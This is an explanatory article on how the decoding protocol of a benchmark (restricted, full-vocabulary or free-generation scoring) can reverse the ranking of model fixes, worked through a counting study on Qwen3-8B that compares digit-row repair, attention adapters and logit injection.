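# How the Decoding Protocol of a Benchmark Can Decide Which Model Fix Looks Best

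## How a model's answer is read, and how the reading can change a ranking

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that developers use to measure what a language model can do. The model produces a score for every fragment of text that could come next, rather than an answer, so the evaluator needs rules for turning those scores into a grade. These rules, called the decoding protocol, cover the wording of the prompt, the permitted answers, the sampling method, the length limit, and the parser (the program that extracts an answer from written text).

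Developers also use benchmarks to choose between fixes. A fix, or intervention, is any change meant to improve a model on a task, such as editing a few weights, adding a small adapter to frozen weights, training the model further, or adding an extra step at decoding. Scoring two fixes for the same weakness and keeping the winner is fine if the same fix wins under every reasonable protocol. But one fix can score higher than the other when the evaluator considers only the permitted answers, and lower when the evaluator considers the whole vocabulary.

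### From a question to a list of logits

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters (Hugging Face, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*). The set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

The model's layers turn the prompt into an internal state, which in Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The output head is a matrix with one row per token, and multiplying a token's row by the internal state gives that token's raw score, called its logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. This preserves the order, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Greedy decoding picks that token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again,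 until the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a study of why models miscount, uses this question: "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." Suppose the passage mentions three cats and the model gives the logits below. The figures are invented, and for simplicity every token not listed has a negligible probability.

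| Next token | Logit | Probability, all tokens | Probability, digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 9.0 | 62.4% | – |
| "Let" | 8.2 | 28.0% | – |
| "3" | 6.5 | 5.1% | 53.4% |
| "4" | 6.1 | 3.4% | 35.8% |
| "2" | 4.9 | 1.0% | 10.8% |

### Three ways of scoring the same logits

Restricted scoring takes the highest-scoring token from a short list of permitted answers, here the digits 1 to 9. That token is "3", so the answer is marked correct. Full-vocabulary scoring takes the highest-scoring token overall, which is a line break, so the answer is marked wrong. In free generation, greedy decoding continues past the line break. If the model then writes "There are 3 cats", a parser that extracts numbers will return the correct one.

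The same logits therefore get credit, then no credit, then credit again, depending on how the answer is read. Restricted scoring can look reassuring because it divides the probability of "3" by the total for the digits. As the last column of the table shows, this turns 5.1% into 53.4% and leaves out the 90% of probability that lay on non-digit tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both the raw and the renormalised probability as measures of a model's confidence, and notes that neither is the probability of the final answer a model writes after reasoning.

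*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast how many readers in a hundred would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the small model Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter "A", which answers the multiple-choice question instead of giving a forecast. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion. Restricted scoring, which considers only those numbers, still returned a forecast of 50. When the model wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on the next line.

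Evaluators often choose a protocol for practical reasons. The original code for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. In a made-up example from Hugging Face, the correct letter ranks first among the four, but the token the model would have produced is the word "Zygote". The original code would score this as correct. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, would not, because it required the letter as generated text. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) attributes the preference for generated letters to the lack of token probabilities in many commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3.

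Each way of scoring involves further choices that can matter. An answer letter preceded by a space is usually a different token from the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares reading the letter with the space, after a prompt that ends in "Answer:", with reading the bare letter, after a prompt that already ends in a space. An evaluator who looks for the wrong form reads the logit of the wrong token.

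In free generation, the parser similarly determines which answer is scored. Garcia's parser takes the first whole number in a text of up to eight tokens. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies models' preference for certain answer positions, instead takes the last explicit answer in a chain of reasoning, or the last standalone letter if there is no explicit answer, and excludes the item if there is neither. Given the sentence "I see 2 by the door and 1 on the wall, so 3", a first-number rule returns 2 and a last-number rule returns 3. Excluding unparsed items also gives a higher accuracy than marking them wrong, unless the model gets nothing right.

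### The single-token identity

When the answer is a single token, restricted and full-vocabulary accuracy are exactly related. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines the two tokens used in this relation. The best candidate is the token with the highest logit in the permitted set, and the best overall token is the one with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

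The correct token belongs to the permitted set, and the permitted set belongs to the vocabulary. To be the best overall token, the correct token must therefore also be the best candidate. Every item the model gets right under full-vocabulary scoring is an item it gets right under restricted scoring. The reverse does not hold, since some token outside the permitted set may have a higher logit still. Call the share of restricted successes that survive this wider comparison the on-format rate. Then, leaving ties aside,

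full-vocabulary accuracy = restricted accuracy × on-format rate.

This is the rule for conditional probability, so it assumes nothing about how the model works. Because the on-format rate cannot exceed 1, restricted accuracy can never be the lower of the two when the weights, items and prompts are the same.

Karim and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, could recall a word that the prompt had assigned to a key, after 128 tokens of filler. When the filler was varied but contained a competing word a dozen times, the model scored 99.4% if its answer was read as the best candidate and 97.9% if it was read as the best overall token. When the filler was one repeated token, the scores were 99.6% and 6.5%. The score restricted to candidates was therefore almost the same in both conditions, while the on-format rate fell from about 0.98 to about 0.07.

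The on-format rate counts only the items where the right answer already beats the other permitted answers, so it is not quite the same as the share of all items on which the top token is a permitted one. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that wider share as 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B on MMLU. The same model scored 68.9% under restricted scoring and 61.7% over the full vocabulary, which implies an on-format rate of 89.6%. The two rates will often be close, but only the on-format rate, multiplied by the restricted score, gives the full-vocabulary score exactly.

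The identity can also be used to check published tables. Karim and colleagues report 36.9% accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B using the best candidate and 38.5% using the best overall token. Cappelletti and colleagues report 97.4% restricted and 98.0% full-vocabulary accuracy for Qwen-2-7B. Neither pair can come from the same logits scored against the same permitted tokens. The gaps are small and do not affect the main results of either paper. They might be due to slightly different token lists in the two measurements. Cappelletti and colleagues, for instance, accept a letter preceded by spaces or line breaks.

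### Why free generation escapes the identity

Full-vocabulary scoring checks only the first token. Free generation lets the model continue, so it can open with a line break or a phrase and still reach the right answer. Accuracy can even be higher than under restricted scoring. Garcia scored the unmodified Qwen3-8B on the same counting task in all three ways and found accuracies of 16.8% under restricted scoring, 0.0% over the full vocabulary and 25.5% in free generation. The model's first token was never a digit, but it produced a digit within eight tokens on nearly every prompt.

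One explanation for such gaps is that the words a model writes first become part of its prompt, so the logits at a later position differ from those at the first. Another is that a permitted token in first position may not be an answer, as in Cappelletti and colleagues' example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Both restricted and full-vocabulary scoring can record this reply as A.

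Guo and colleagues have evidence against assuming that free generation reflects a model's judgment more faithfully than the other two protocols. They compared forecasts read from free text with forecasts read by restricted scoring after an answer stem, a phrase such as "Out of 100 such readers, about" placed at the start of the model's reply. The free-text forecasts were worse at distinguishing readers who would succeed from those who would fail, by 0.077 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also hardly varied, with Qwen3-14B writing 70 for 232 of 240 passages. Free generation is the natural test for a product that shows users free text, but it is still a protocol with its own parser and length limit.

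### When the ranking reverses

Suppose fix A beats fix B under restricted scoring. By the identity, A falls behind over the full vocabulary if its restricted accuracy times its on-format rate is smaller than the same product for B. Rearranging gives the condition for a ranking reversal:

(on-format rate of B ÷ on-format rate of A) > (restricted accuracy of A ÷ restricted accuracy of B).

In words, B's advantage in on-format rate must exceed A's advantage in restricted accuracy, with both advantages taken as ratios.

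In an invented example, fix A scores 80% under restricted scoring with an on-format rate of 0.5, and fix B scores 60% with a rate of 0.9. A's restricted accuracy is about 1.33 times B's, but B's on-format rate is 1.8 times A's. Because the second ratio is larger, the order flips over the full vocabulary, where A scores 40% and B scores 54%. If B's on-format rate had been two thirds, the fixes would have tied at 40%.

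B's full-vocabulary score cannot exceed its restricted score of 60%. If A's on-format rate were above 0.75, A would score more than 60% over the full vocabulary, and no reversal would be possible, whatever B's on-format rate. A developer can therefore sometimes rule out a reversal from A's full-vocabulary score and B's restricted score alone.

In Cappelletti and colleagues' figures, the ranking of two models reverses with the scoring method, though the comparison is between separate models rather than fixes. On MMLU, Microsoft's Phi-4 led Qwen-2-7B by 76.4% to 68.9% under restricted scoring but trailed by 8.9% to 61.7% over the full vocabulary. Phi-4's restricted accuracy was 1.1 times Qwen's, while Qwen's on-format rate was 7.7 times Phi-4's.

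The same source shows how much the apparent value of a fix can depend on the scoring. The fix was the answer stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it raised restricted accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4% and full-vocabulary accuracy from 6.4% to 64.0%. A hypothetical rival fix that added 10 points of restricted accuracy but left the on-format rate at about 0.10 would score higher under restricted scoring (73.1% against 68.4%) and much lower over the full vocabulary (roughly 7% against 64%). Such a fix is plausible because many fixes aim to rank the right answer above the wrong ones and do little about the rest of the vocabulary.

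### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The identity applies to one set of weights on one set of items. Two published scores for "the same fix" may not meet this condition, because the researchers may have retrained the fix for the second protocol or changed the prompt or the length limit. In a matched comparison, only the named factor differs. Showing that the protocol reverses a ranking therefore requires four scores, one for each fix under each protocol. Each fix must keep the same weights under both protocols, and all four scores must use the same items, prompts and budgets.

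Matching can change the conclusion. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, looked again at reports that forcing a model to follow a format makes it reason worse. They held the prompt, the expected format and, in some tests, the written reasoning fixed, and concluded that most of the apparent harm had come from differences in prompts and formats. (They also prove a version of the inequality for answers of several tokens.)

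Fixes that act at decoding are hard to compare with other fixes because they alter the protocol itself. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one extra space after "Answer:" took Google's small Gemma3 1B from 43% to 0% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Penalising every token outside the permitted set and listing the permitted answers in the prompt brought accuracy back above 40%. The repair is real for a product that applies the same penalty, but much of it amounts to moving from full-vocabulary scoring towards restricted scoring. Anyone comparing it with a fix that edits weights would have to specify which protocol is used to score the edited model.

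### Choosing a fix by its score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. They then favour whatever raises the measure, including changes that don't improve what it was supposed to track.

Choosing among fixes by a score puts this kind of pressure on the score, even if no one trains a model on the benchmark. A developer who tries twenty fixes and keeps the one that scores highest is searching for the maximum, as a training algorithm would. Cappelletti and colleagues chose their answer stem this way, after it did consistently well in preliminary trials. They then tested it over the full vocabulary and compared it with free generation, which could have shown that the stem was a poor choice.

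Without a second test of that sort, a developer who selects on restricted accuracy is maximising one factor in the identity and ignoring the other, the on-format rate. A fix that raises restricted accuracy a little but greatly lowers the on-format rate will beat one that raises restricted accuracy slightly less and also raises the on-format rate. If the finished system also picks the best of four permitted labels, the on-format rate doesn't affect what users see, and restricted accuracy is the right thing to maximise. If the system writes text, the developer has selected for a quantity that may have little to do with how often users get a correct answer.

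## Counting: repairing the output head or adapting attention

In the study behind the previous section's cat question, Garcia applies several fixes to one weakness in one model and scores most of them under more than one protocol. Garcia wanted to know why language models miscount things that are plainly in the prompt, and argues that the model forms a correct count but fails to turn it into the right digit. The fixes are partly tests of this explanation against the alternative that the model never forms a correct count. One fix retrains nine rows of the output head. Another leaves the output head unchanged and adapts the attention layers that feed it.

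### The prompts and the probes

The prompts are synthetic passages that mention an animal a fixed number of times among mentions of similar animals. Garcia varied the count, the distracting animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the mentions, which gave 216 combinations and 4,320 prompts. The tests of the fixes use only counts from 1 to 9 because each is a single token. In an example from Garcia's plain-language account, a passage mentions three cats near a pond, two dogs, and then three more cats, so the answer is six. When Qwen3-8B has to choose among the nine digits, it gets such questions right about 14% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

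Qwen3-8B is the main model, with smaller checks on Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for Qwen3-8B and an output head separate from the input embeddings, which the smaller Qwen3 models lack. Because the head is separate, retraining the output row for "3" does not change how the model reads a "3" in its prompt.

To find out whether the model holds a count internally, Garcia used linear probes. A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on a model's internal states to recover some property of the input. Garcia's probes are linear regressions:

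estimated count = **w** · **h** + b.

Here **h** is the internal state at some layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight in **w**, adds up the results, and adds a constant b to get the estimate. The probe does not change the model.

The usual measure of a probe's success is R², the share of the variation in the true counts that its estimates account for. R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. At the last token of the prompt, Garcia's probes reached an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. The layer-2 probe's estimates were off by 0.18 on average, and rounding them to the nearest whole number gave the right count on 96.0% of test prompts.

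With 4,096 weights, a probe might fit almost anything. Garcia therefore also trained probes on shuffled counts, which have no connection to the passages, and their average R² on this control was slightly below zero. A separate worry is that a model may never use what a probe can recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation reads. Garcia's proposal is a specific version of this, in which the count survives to the end but the output head cannot read it. (Probes also recovered the true count behind most wrong answers in a study of list lengths by Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*.)

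### A count at right angles to the digits

A token's logit is the same kind of sum as the probe's estimate, with the token's output row in place of the weights. This sum, called a dot product, also has a geometric form:

logit = length of the row × length of the state × cosine of the angle between them.

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

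Suppose a model's internal state is just two numbers, (6, 2), and the first is the count. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the 6. But a token whose output row is (0, 1.5) gets a logit of 3 whatever the count is, because that row gives the count zero weight.

Garcia reports something close to this in Qwen3-8B. The absolute cosine between the probes' weights and the output rows for number tokens averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at every layer. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 0.012, so the count direction is about as unrelated to those rows as a random direction would be. The type of probe made little difference, with four types applied to the last few layers giving values between 0.011 and 0.040.

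Low cosines are common by chance in so many dimensions, so Garcia also needed a case where the cosine was higher. A probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, about three times the count probe's figure in the same comparison. On MMLU, where Qwen3-8B already does well, the cosine between a probe for the answer and the rows for the letters A to D was 0.31 to 0.48.

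Garcia attributes the misalignment to training, which pulls each token's output row toward the internal states that usually come before that token. Digits mostly appear in dates, ordinals and numbered lists, and a "6" rarely follows a passage with six cats to count. If this is right, more training on digits in general should not help. When Garcia fine-tuned the nine digit rows for 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7", the cosine hardly changed and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Fine-tuning on counting raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%.

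Garcia had started from *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), which reports that 95% to 99% of the training signal, measured by gradient size, is lost on its way back through the output head. Garcia wondered whether this loss made the count unreadable, but the counting experiments do not test that. Other papers on counting disagree about whether the output head is at fault. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also find digit rows at right angles to the count, whereas Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traces the error to a late block that overwrites a correct count.

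### The fixes

**Digit-row repair** retrains only the output rows for the tokens "1" to "9", using counting prompts. This changes 36,864 parameters (nine rows of 4,096) out of about 620 million in the output head. The training is meant to turn each digit's row toward the model's internal states for that count. When Garcia shuffled the trained rows among the digits as a control, the gain disappeared.

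**LoRA on attention** changes the model's internal states. An attention layer computes a query and a value for each position. The query determines how strongly that position draws on each earlier one, and the value is the content that later positions can draw from it. Garcia adapted the matrices that compute queries and values in all 36 layers, training for 200 steps. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. The rank, here 16, is the width of the thin matrices. Each layer needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) parameters for queries and 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) for values, or 212,992 in total. All 36 layers need 7.67 million, 208 times as many as the digit-row repair.

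**Injection** bypasses the output head's reading of the count. A probe at an early layer estimates the count, and the decoder adds a bonus to the digit logits according to that estimate. In the soft version, the bonus for digit k is

α × exp(−(estimate − k)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.5.

If the estimate is 3.1 and the strength α is 10, the token "3" gains 9.8, "4" gains 2.0 and "2" gains 0.9. The hard version rounds the estimate and adds 100 to the logit of that digit, enough to outrank every other token. Garcia treats injection as a diagnostic tool, since a deployed model would need a separate probe for every such task. A more direct test ignores the logits and outputs the rounded estimate, which gives an upper bound on what the probe can achieve.

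**Rescaling** multiplies the nine digit rows by a constant, without any training. A constant of 3, for example, triples every digit's logit. The order among the digits stays the same, so restricted accuracy cannot change, but digits with positive logits rise relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

### The scores side by side

Garcia ran the experiments over time with different prompts and length limits, then collected the main results in a "harmonized" table. The table covers entity counting, Garcia's name for the animal task, on Qwen3-8B. Figures after ± are standard deviations between training runs, and ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

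| Method | Restricted (digits 1–9) | Full vocabulary | Greedy generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit-row repair | 60.7% ± 3.1 | 60.3% ± 2.8 | 0.0% |
| LoRA on queries and values | 96.0% ± 1.3 | 91.7% ± 4.5 | 83.1% ± 7.2 |
| Soft injection | 13.2% | – | – |
| Hard injection | 98.7% (97.4–99.4) | – | 72.4% (69.6–75.4) |
| Rounded probe estimate | 98.7% (97.4–99.4) | – | 96.0% (94.7–97.2) |
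| Digit rows × 3 | – | 26.5% | – |

Most entries are based on three runs with 200 test prompts each. The baseline differs from the one in the previous section, which comes from a separate five-run sweep.

LoRA beats the digit-row repair in all three columns, though its lead grows from 35 points under restricted scoring to 83 in generation. Two other rankings reverse between these protocols. Hard injection beats LoRA by 98.7% to 96.0% under restricted scoring but trails it by 72.4% to 83.1% in generation. Compared with leaving the model unchanged, the digit-row repair raises the restricted score by 47 points but lowers the generation score from 7.2% to 0. In an older protocol that permitted only digits, the repair beat an earlier attention adapter by 93.8% to 84.0%, which would have given a developer good reason to choose the repair, a much smaller fix.

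Several rows of the table combine results from different set-ups. The 60.7% and 60.3% for digit-row repair come from two sets of trained rows. For the full-vocabulary figure, Garcia trained the digit rows with a different target, which required the right digit to outscore the strongest non-digit token by a margin. The 0.0% in generation comes from the ordinary repair.

LoRA's generation score is the average across five adapters that Garcia trained on a mixture of animal counting, character counting and addition. Their scores ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three adapters trained only on animal counting scored 97.0%, 96.5% and 94.5%, so the table probably understates how well LoRA can do at animal counting in generation.

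The generation score for hard injection comes from a run that used the soft formula at a strength of 20, on plain prompts with a 15-token limit. At a strength of 10, the score was 4.4%. Of the 248 errors at a strength of 20, 83.5% were replies that put something else before the digit and 3.2% were wrong digits. Most of the shortfall against LoRA therefore comes from the form of the reply.

Soft injection's failure is harder to explain. Garcia attributes it to non-digit tokens, which had the highest logit on all 600 baseline prompts, too high for a modest bonus to the digits to overcome. But the 13.2% was measured under restricted scoring, which excludes non-digit tokens. Soft injection had scored 96.3% in an earlier test on a single run. If both scores compare only the nine digits, competition from other tokens cannot explain the difference.

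### Why the digits lose to spaces and line breaks

By the logit formula, if two tokens' rows are at the same acute angle to the internal state, the token with the longer row gets the higher logit. Garcia found that the digit rows in Qwen3-8B's output head are short, with an average length of 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary. About 84% of all tokens have rows longer than the digit average. The row for a line break has a length of 1.835, so at the same angle its logit would be 26% higher than the average digit's.

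The rows for spaces, line breaks and common punctuation have cosines above 0.50 with the average direction of the digit rows. An internal state that raises the scores of digits in general therefore tends to raise the scores of these tokens too, which makes the competition even closer. The digit rows also resemble each other, with an average cosine of 0.735, so it is difficult to raise the score of one digit without raising the others.

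As further evidence, Garcia offers a simulation in which no digit had the highest logit for any of 10,000 random internal states. This adds little, because even if all of the roughly 152,000 tokens were equally likely to have the highest logit, one of the nine digit tokens would be expected to have it less than once in 10,000 draws.

Rescaling is a much better test. On the prompts Garcia used for it, the unmodified model scored 26.8% under restricted scoring and 0% over the full vocabulary. Doubling or tripling the length of the digit rows raised the full-vocabulary score to about 26.5% and did not change the restricted score. The on-format rate from the previous section therefore rose from 0 to about 0.99. Changing row length closed nearly the whole gap between the two protocols, but it did not help the model choose between a "5" and a "6", which requires changing the directions of the rows.

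This separates two things a fix can do. It can make the right digit score higher than the other digits, which Garcia calls directional alignment, or make digits score higher than non-digit tokens, which Garcia calls routing. Rescaling does only routing. The ordinary digit-row repair is meant to improve directional alignment, and the version with the margin is meant to do both.

Competition from other tokens does not explain why the repair reaches only about 60% accuracy under restricted scoring, although Garcia suggests at one point that it does. Restricted scoring excludes non-digit tokens. The repair was right on 92.3% of passages with a count of 1 and 100% with a count of 2, but only 30.6% with a count of 7. Garcia connects this with each digit's position in the unmodified model's ranking of all tokens, where "1" was 9th and "7" was 70th. However, "9" ranked lowest of the digits, at 93rd,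 and the repair was right on 71.9% of passages with a count of 9.

A better-fitting explanation is that passages with the same count leave the model in very different internal states. Garcia found that 84% of the variation in those states lies between prompts with the same answer, and the repair's nine fixed rows have to work for all of them. For a simpler task, giving the length of a list in a fixed template, the share is 56%, and the repair reaches 99.2%. A lack of trainable rows does not seem to be the problem, because the repair reached 67.5% with both nine and 59 rows when Garcia used a stronger training method.

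### Why the repaired rows fail in generation

When Qwen3-8B writes freely on these prompts, it often begins with something like "Let's see, I need to count". Garcia's explanation for the 0.0% is based on the fact that the repair changes neither the row for "Let" nor the internal state at the end of the prompt, which together determine the logit of "Let". The model therefore still writes "Let" unless one of the nine new digit logits is higher. At the next position, a digit logit must again exceed the logit of the word the model would otherwise write. The repair has no visible effect until this happens, and by then the reply may have reached its length limit.

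The states at these later positions also differ from those on which Garcia trained the rows. Garcia trained them to read a count from the state at the last token of a prompt, where the next token was supposed to be the answer. The training did not include states like the one after "Let's see, I need to".

Garcia masked every non-digit token during generation to check that the repaired rows still held the right mapping. The repaired model then scored 59.2%, against 14.2% for the unrepaired model with the same mask. Garcia takes this as confirmation that the failure in free generation is a routing failure. But the masked score was almost guaranteed to agree with the restricted score of 60.7%, because greedy decoding under the mask starts with the same digit that restricted scoring picks. The test shows that the weights work as intended when a system enforces the format, and it would be the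 relevant test for a product that does so.

The explanation accounts for a repair that fails to help, but it is less clear why the repair would lower the score. On plain prompts with a 15-token limit, the unmodified model scored 0.1%, so its score could hardly fall. In the harmonized table it scored 7.2%, and a repair with no effect on the text should have kept those correct answers.

### What the attention adapter changes

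LoRA on attention changes the internal state at every position in the text before that state reaches the output head. This can change all of the roughly 152,000 logits, so training can raise the logit of the right digit and lower that of the line break at the same time.

Garcia looked for the change at several points in the network. At layer 2, where a probe could first recover the count almost perfectly, the cosine between the count direction and the digit rows stayed near 0.01, so the adapter had not rotated the early representation toward the digits. At the last layer, the R² of a probe rose from 0.974 to 0.998. Garcia also used the logit lens there, which applies the output head to a layer's internal state to see which token it would favour. The median rank of the correct digit improved from 55,980th to 1st when pooled over three runs, but in one of those runs it only reached 838th.

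These ranks are difficult to reconcile with Garcia's other measurements. In the comparison of counts described above, the unmodified model ranked the correct digit between 9th and 93rd in the whole vocabulary on the same task. Both analyses show that the correct digit is not ranked first before any fix, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which starting rank is right.

There is stronger evidence in the five mixed-task runs, where accuracy in generation exactly equaled accuracy over the full vocabulary every time. This would be expected if the adapted model starts its reply with the digit, because the parser then picks up the same token that full-vocabulary scoring checks. The adapter seems to have taught the model to answer immediately as well as to count better. Both are improvements for a user who asked for "just the number".

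Garcia also tried adapters on other parts of the network, with one run for each. If the fault lay specifically in how attention moves the count, adapting queries and values should have worked best. That adapter reached 63.5% accuracy in this test, while one on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reached 96.0%. Garcia interprets the feed-forward adapter as adding general capacity and the query and value adapter as correcting the routing, because the correct digit's median rank was 3,384th with the feed-forward adapter and 9th with the query and value adapter. But a model that answers correctly 96% of the time must rank the right digit first when it writes it, so the poor rank may only mean that the lens was applied at the wrong position. An adapter on the keys, which attention compares with the queries, had the best median rank (1st) but the worst accuracy (49.5%).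 The experiment supports changing something before the output head, but gives little reason to prefer queries and values.

### Other tasks and the null results

The digit-row repair also raised restricted accuracy on related tasks, from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting a letter in a text, from 57.7% to 99.2% for list length, and from 93.3% to 100.0% for single-digit addition. Over the full vocabulary, however, retraining the digit rows lowered addition accuracy from 88.7% to 56.0%. On animal counting, results for the larger Qwen3-14B were similar to those for the 8B model, with restricted accuracy rising from 11.0% to 58.2%.

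If models fail at counting because the output head cannot decode an answer they have already computed, repairing the head should do little on tasks where it already decodes the answer or where the model has not yet computed one. On MMLU, an example of the first case, retraining the rows for the answer letters lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 70.2% to 55.6%. Garcia calls this a null result, but a loss of almost 15 points matters to anyone who applies the repair without checking whether the task needs it.

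GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is an example of the second. Garcia used 1,360 problems with single-digit answers. The probes detected essentially no trace of the answer at the end of the prompt (R² between about −0.1 and 0.06), presumably because the model has to work through the steps first. With the repair, restricted accuracy went from 9.6% ± 2.0 to 12.8% ± 2.9, which is close to chance. DROP, a reading test whose answers often require counting or arithmetic, fell in between. The probes had an R² of about 0.21, and the repair raised accuracy from 20.0% to 28.0%.

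The repair can also damage counting itself when the prompt format changes. When prompted in its normal chat format, Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers and gets 91% of Garcia's counting questions right without any fix. When Garcia inserted digit rows trained on the synthetic prompts, accuracy in this format fell to 45.6% for object types included in the training and 43.0% for new ones.

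## Which of the counting reversals survive a matched comparison

Garcia describes a "protocol-dependent ordering" of two fixes for counting. On this account, repairing the digit rows is enough when the decoder permits only digits, but adapting attention works better when the decoder permits any token.

The study's scores contain three possible reversals in ranking: between the digit-row repair and an attention adapter, between hard injection and an attention adapter, and between the digit-row repair and the unmodified model. Only the last remains when the prompts and weights match, and its size depends heavily on the prompt and the grading rule.

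### Digit-row repair against the attention adapter

The repair beat an attention adapter only in the older test, by 93.8% to 84.0%. Garcia permitted only digits in that test, as in the restricted column of the harmonized table, but the older adapter had about 4 million trainable parameters instead of 7.67 million. The older repair also came from 300 steps of gradient training, and Garcia tested it on a separate pool of 400 held-out prompts. In the harmonized table, the adapter wins under all three protocols, including by 96.0% to 60.7% under restricted scoring.

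So the winner changes between two set-ups that both permit only digits, which means that the decoding protocol can't be the cause.

Most of the change comes from the repair, which scored 33 points lower in the harmonized test, while the adapter scored 12 points higher. The training method explains about 7 points of the drop. The harmonized repair seems to be a ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, and gradient training on the same task reached 67.5%. (Garcia's plain-language account links the 300 steps to the 60.7% result, which appears to merge the two versions.) The remaining 26 points probably come from the prompts. If so, the effect of the prompts was more than twice the 10-point gap between the two fixes in the older test. This effect could not be seen in the unmodified model's score, which was 11.3% in the older set-up and 13.7% in the harmonized one.

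The adapter's lead in full-vocabulary scoring, 91.7% to 60.3%, also needs correcting, because the 60.3% comes from digit rows that Garcia trained for that test. The ridge version scored 0.0% over the full vocabulary in a separate sweep. With the same ridge rows throughout, the repair scores about 60% under restricted scoring and 0% under the other two protocols, and the adapter's full-vocabulary lead grows from 31 points to 92. The adapter's on-format rate is about 0.96 (91.7 ÷ 96.0), and the ridge repair's is 0.

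Garcia's descriptions of the specially trained rows conflict. In one passage, the 60.3% comes from training with a margin over non-digit tokens, but in a footnote, a margin objective gives 42.7% and the 60.3% comes from a separate "optimized" version.

The harmonized table has no generation score for these rows, but we can estimate one. If the right digit is the top token on 60.3% of prompts, greedy replies start with the right digit on those prompts. Garcia's first-number parser would mark them correct unless another digit immediately follows. The generation score should therefore be close to 60%, or higher if some of the other replies give the right number later.

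This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that a fix has to act upstream of the output head to work in real use. Garcia argues this from the 0.0% in generation, but that result supports the conclusion only for the ridge version. Rows trained against the whole vocabulary would probably still score below the adapter, but they should score well above the unmodified model on the same prompts.

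### Hard injection against the attention adapter

Injection beats the adapter under restricted scoring and loses to it in generation, but each method's two scores come from different systems. In generation, injection's 72.4% comes from the soft formula, not hard injection, and the adapter's 83.1% comes from mixed-task training.

The apparent reversal comes from using a weaker injection in generation. If the decoder applied true hard injection at the first step only, every reply would open with the probe's digit. The generation score should then be close to the restricted score of 98.7%, and injection would lead the adapter under both protocols. Injecting at every step could produce "3333", which a first-number parser would mark wrong.

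The grading rule may matter as much as the strength. In the run that produced the 72.4%, about 207 of the 900 replies counted as errors because something else came before the digit. A parser that accepts the first number anywhere in the reply would mark some of these correct. If all of them contained the right count, the score would be 95.4%, close to the 96.0% average of the three adapters that Garcia trained only on animal counting.

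### Digit-row repair against no fix

The best evidence for a reversal is a sweep in which Garcia scored the unmodified model and the ridge repair on the same prompts under all three protocols. It used five random seeds with 400 prompts each and limited replies to eight tokens. The repair raised accuracy from 16.8% to 63.5% under restricted scoring but lowered it from 25.5% to 0.0% in greedy generation. Over the full vocabulary, both scored 0.0% because neither ever ranked a digit first.

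This comparison is matched because the items, prompts, length limit and parser were the same, and the repair kept the same rows under each protocol. In generation, the unmodified model got about 510 of the 2,000 prompts right and the repaired model got none, a difference far too large to be chance.

The repaired model failed because it never wrote a digit within eight tokens, while the unmodified model did so on 99.7% of prompts. The original rows were already producing digits in the internal states reached during generation, so Garcia's explanation that the new rows do not suit those states cannot fully account for the failure.

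Because only the digit rows differ, both models write the same text until one of them writes a digit. When the unmodified model writes that digit, the digit has the highest logit. The repaired model has the same internal state and the same non-digit logits but writes something else, so the repair must have lowered that digit's logit.

The likely cause is the ridge penalty, which favours short rows and hence small logits. Restricted scoring would not detect this, because lowering the logits of all nine digits by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Multiplying the repaired rows by a constant, as Garcia did with the original rows, would be a simple test. If digits reappeared in generation, the cause would be the scale of the new rows, which would be much easier to fix than a fault in the layers below.

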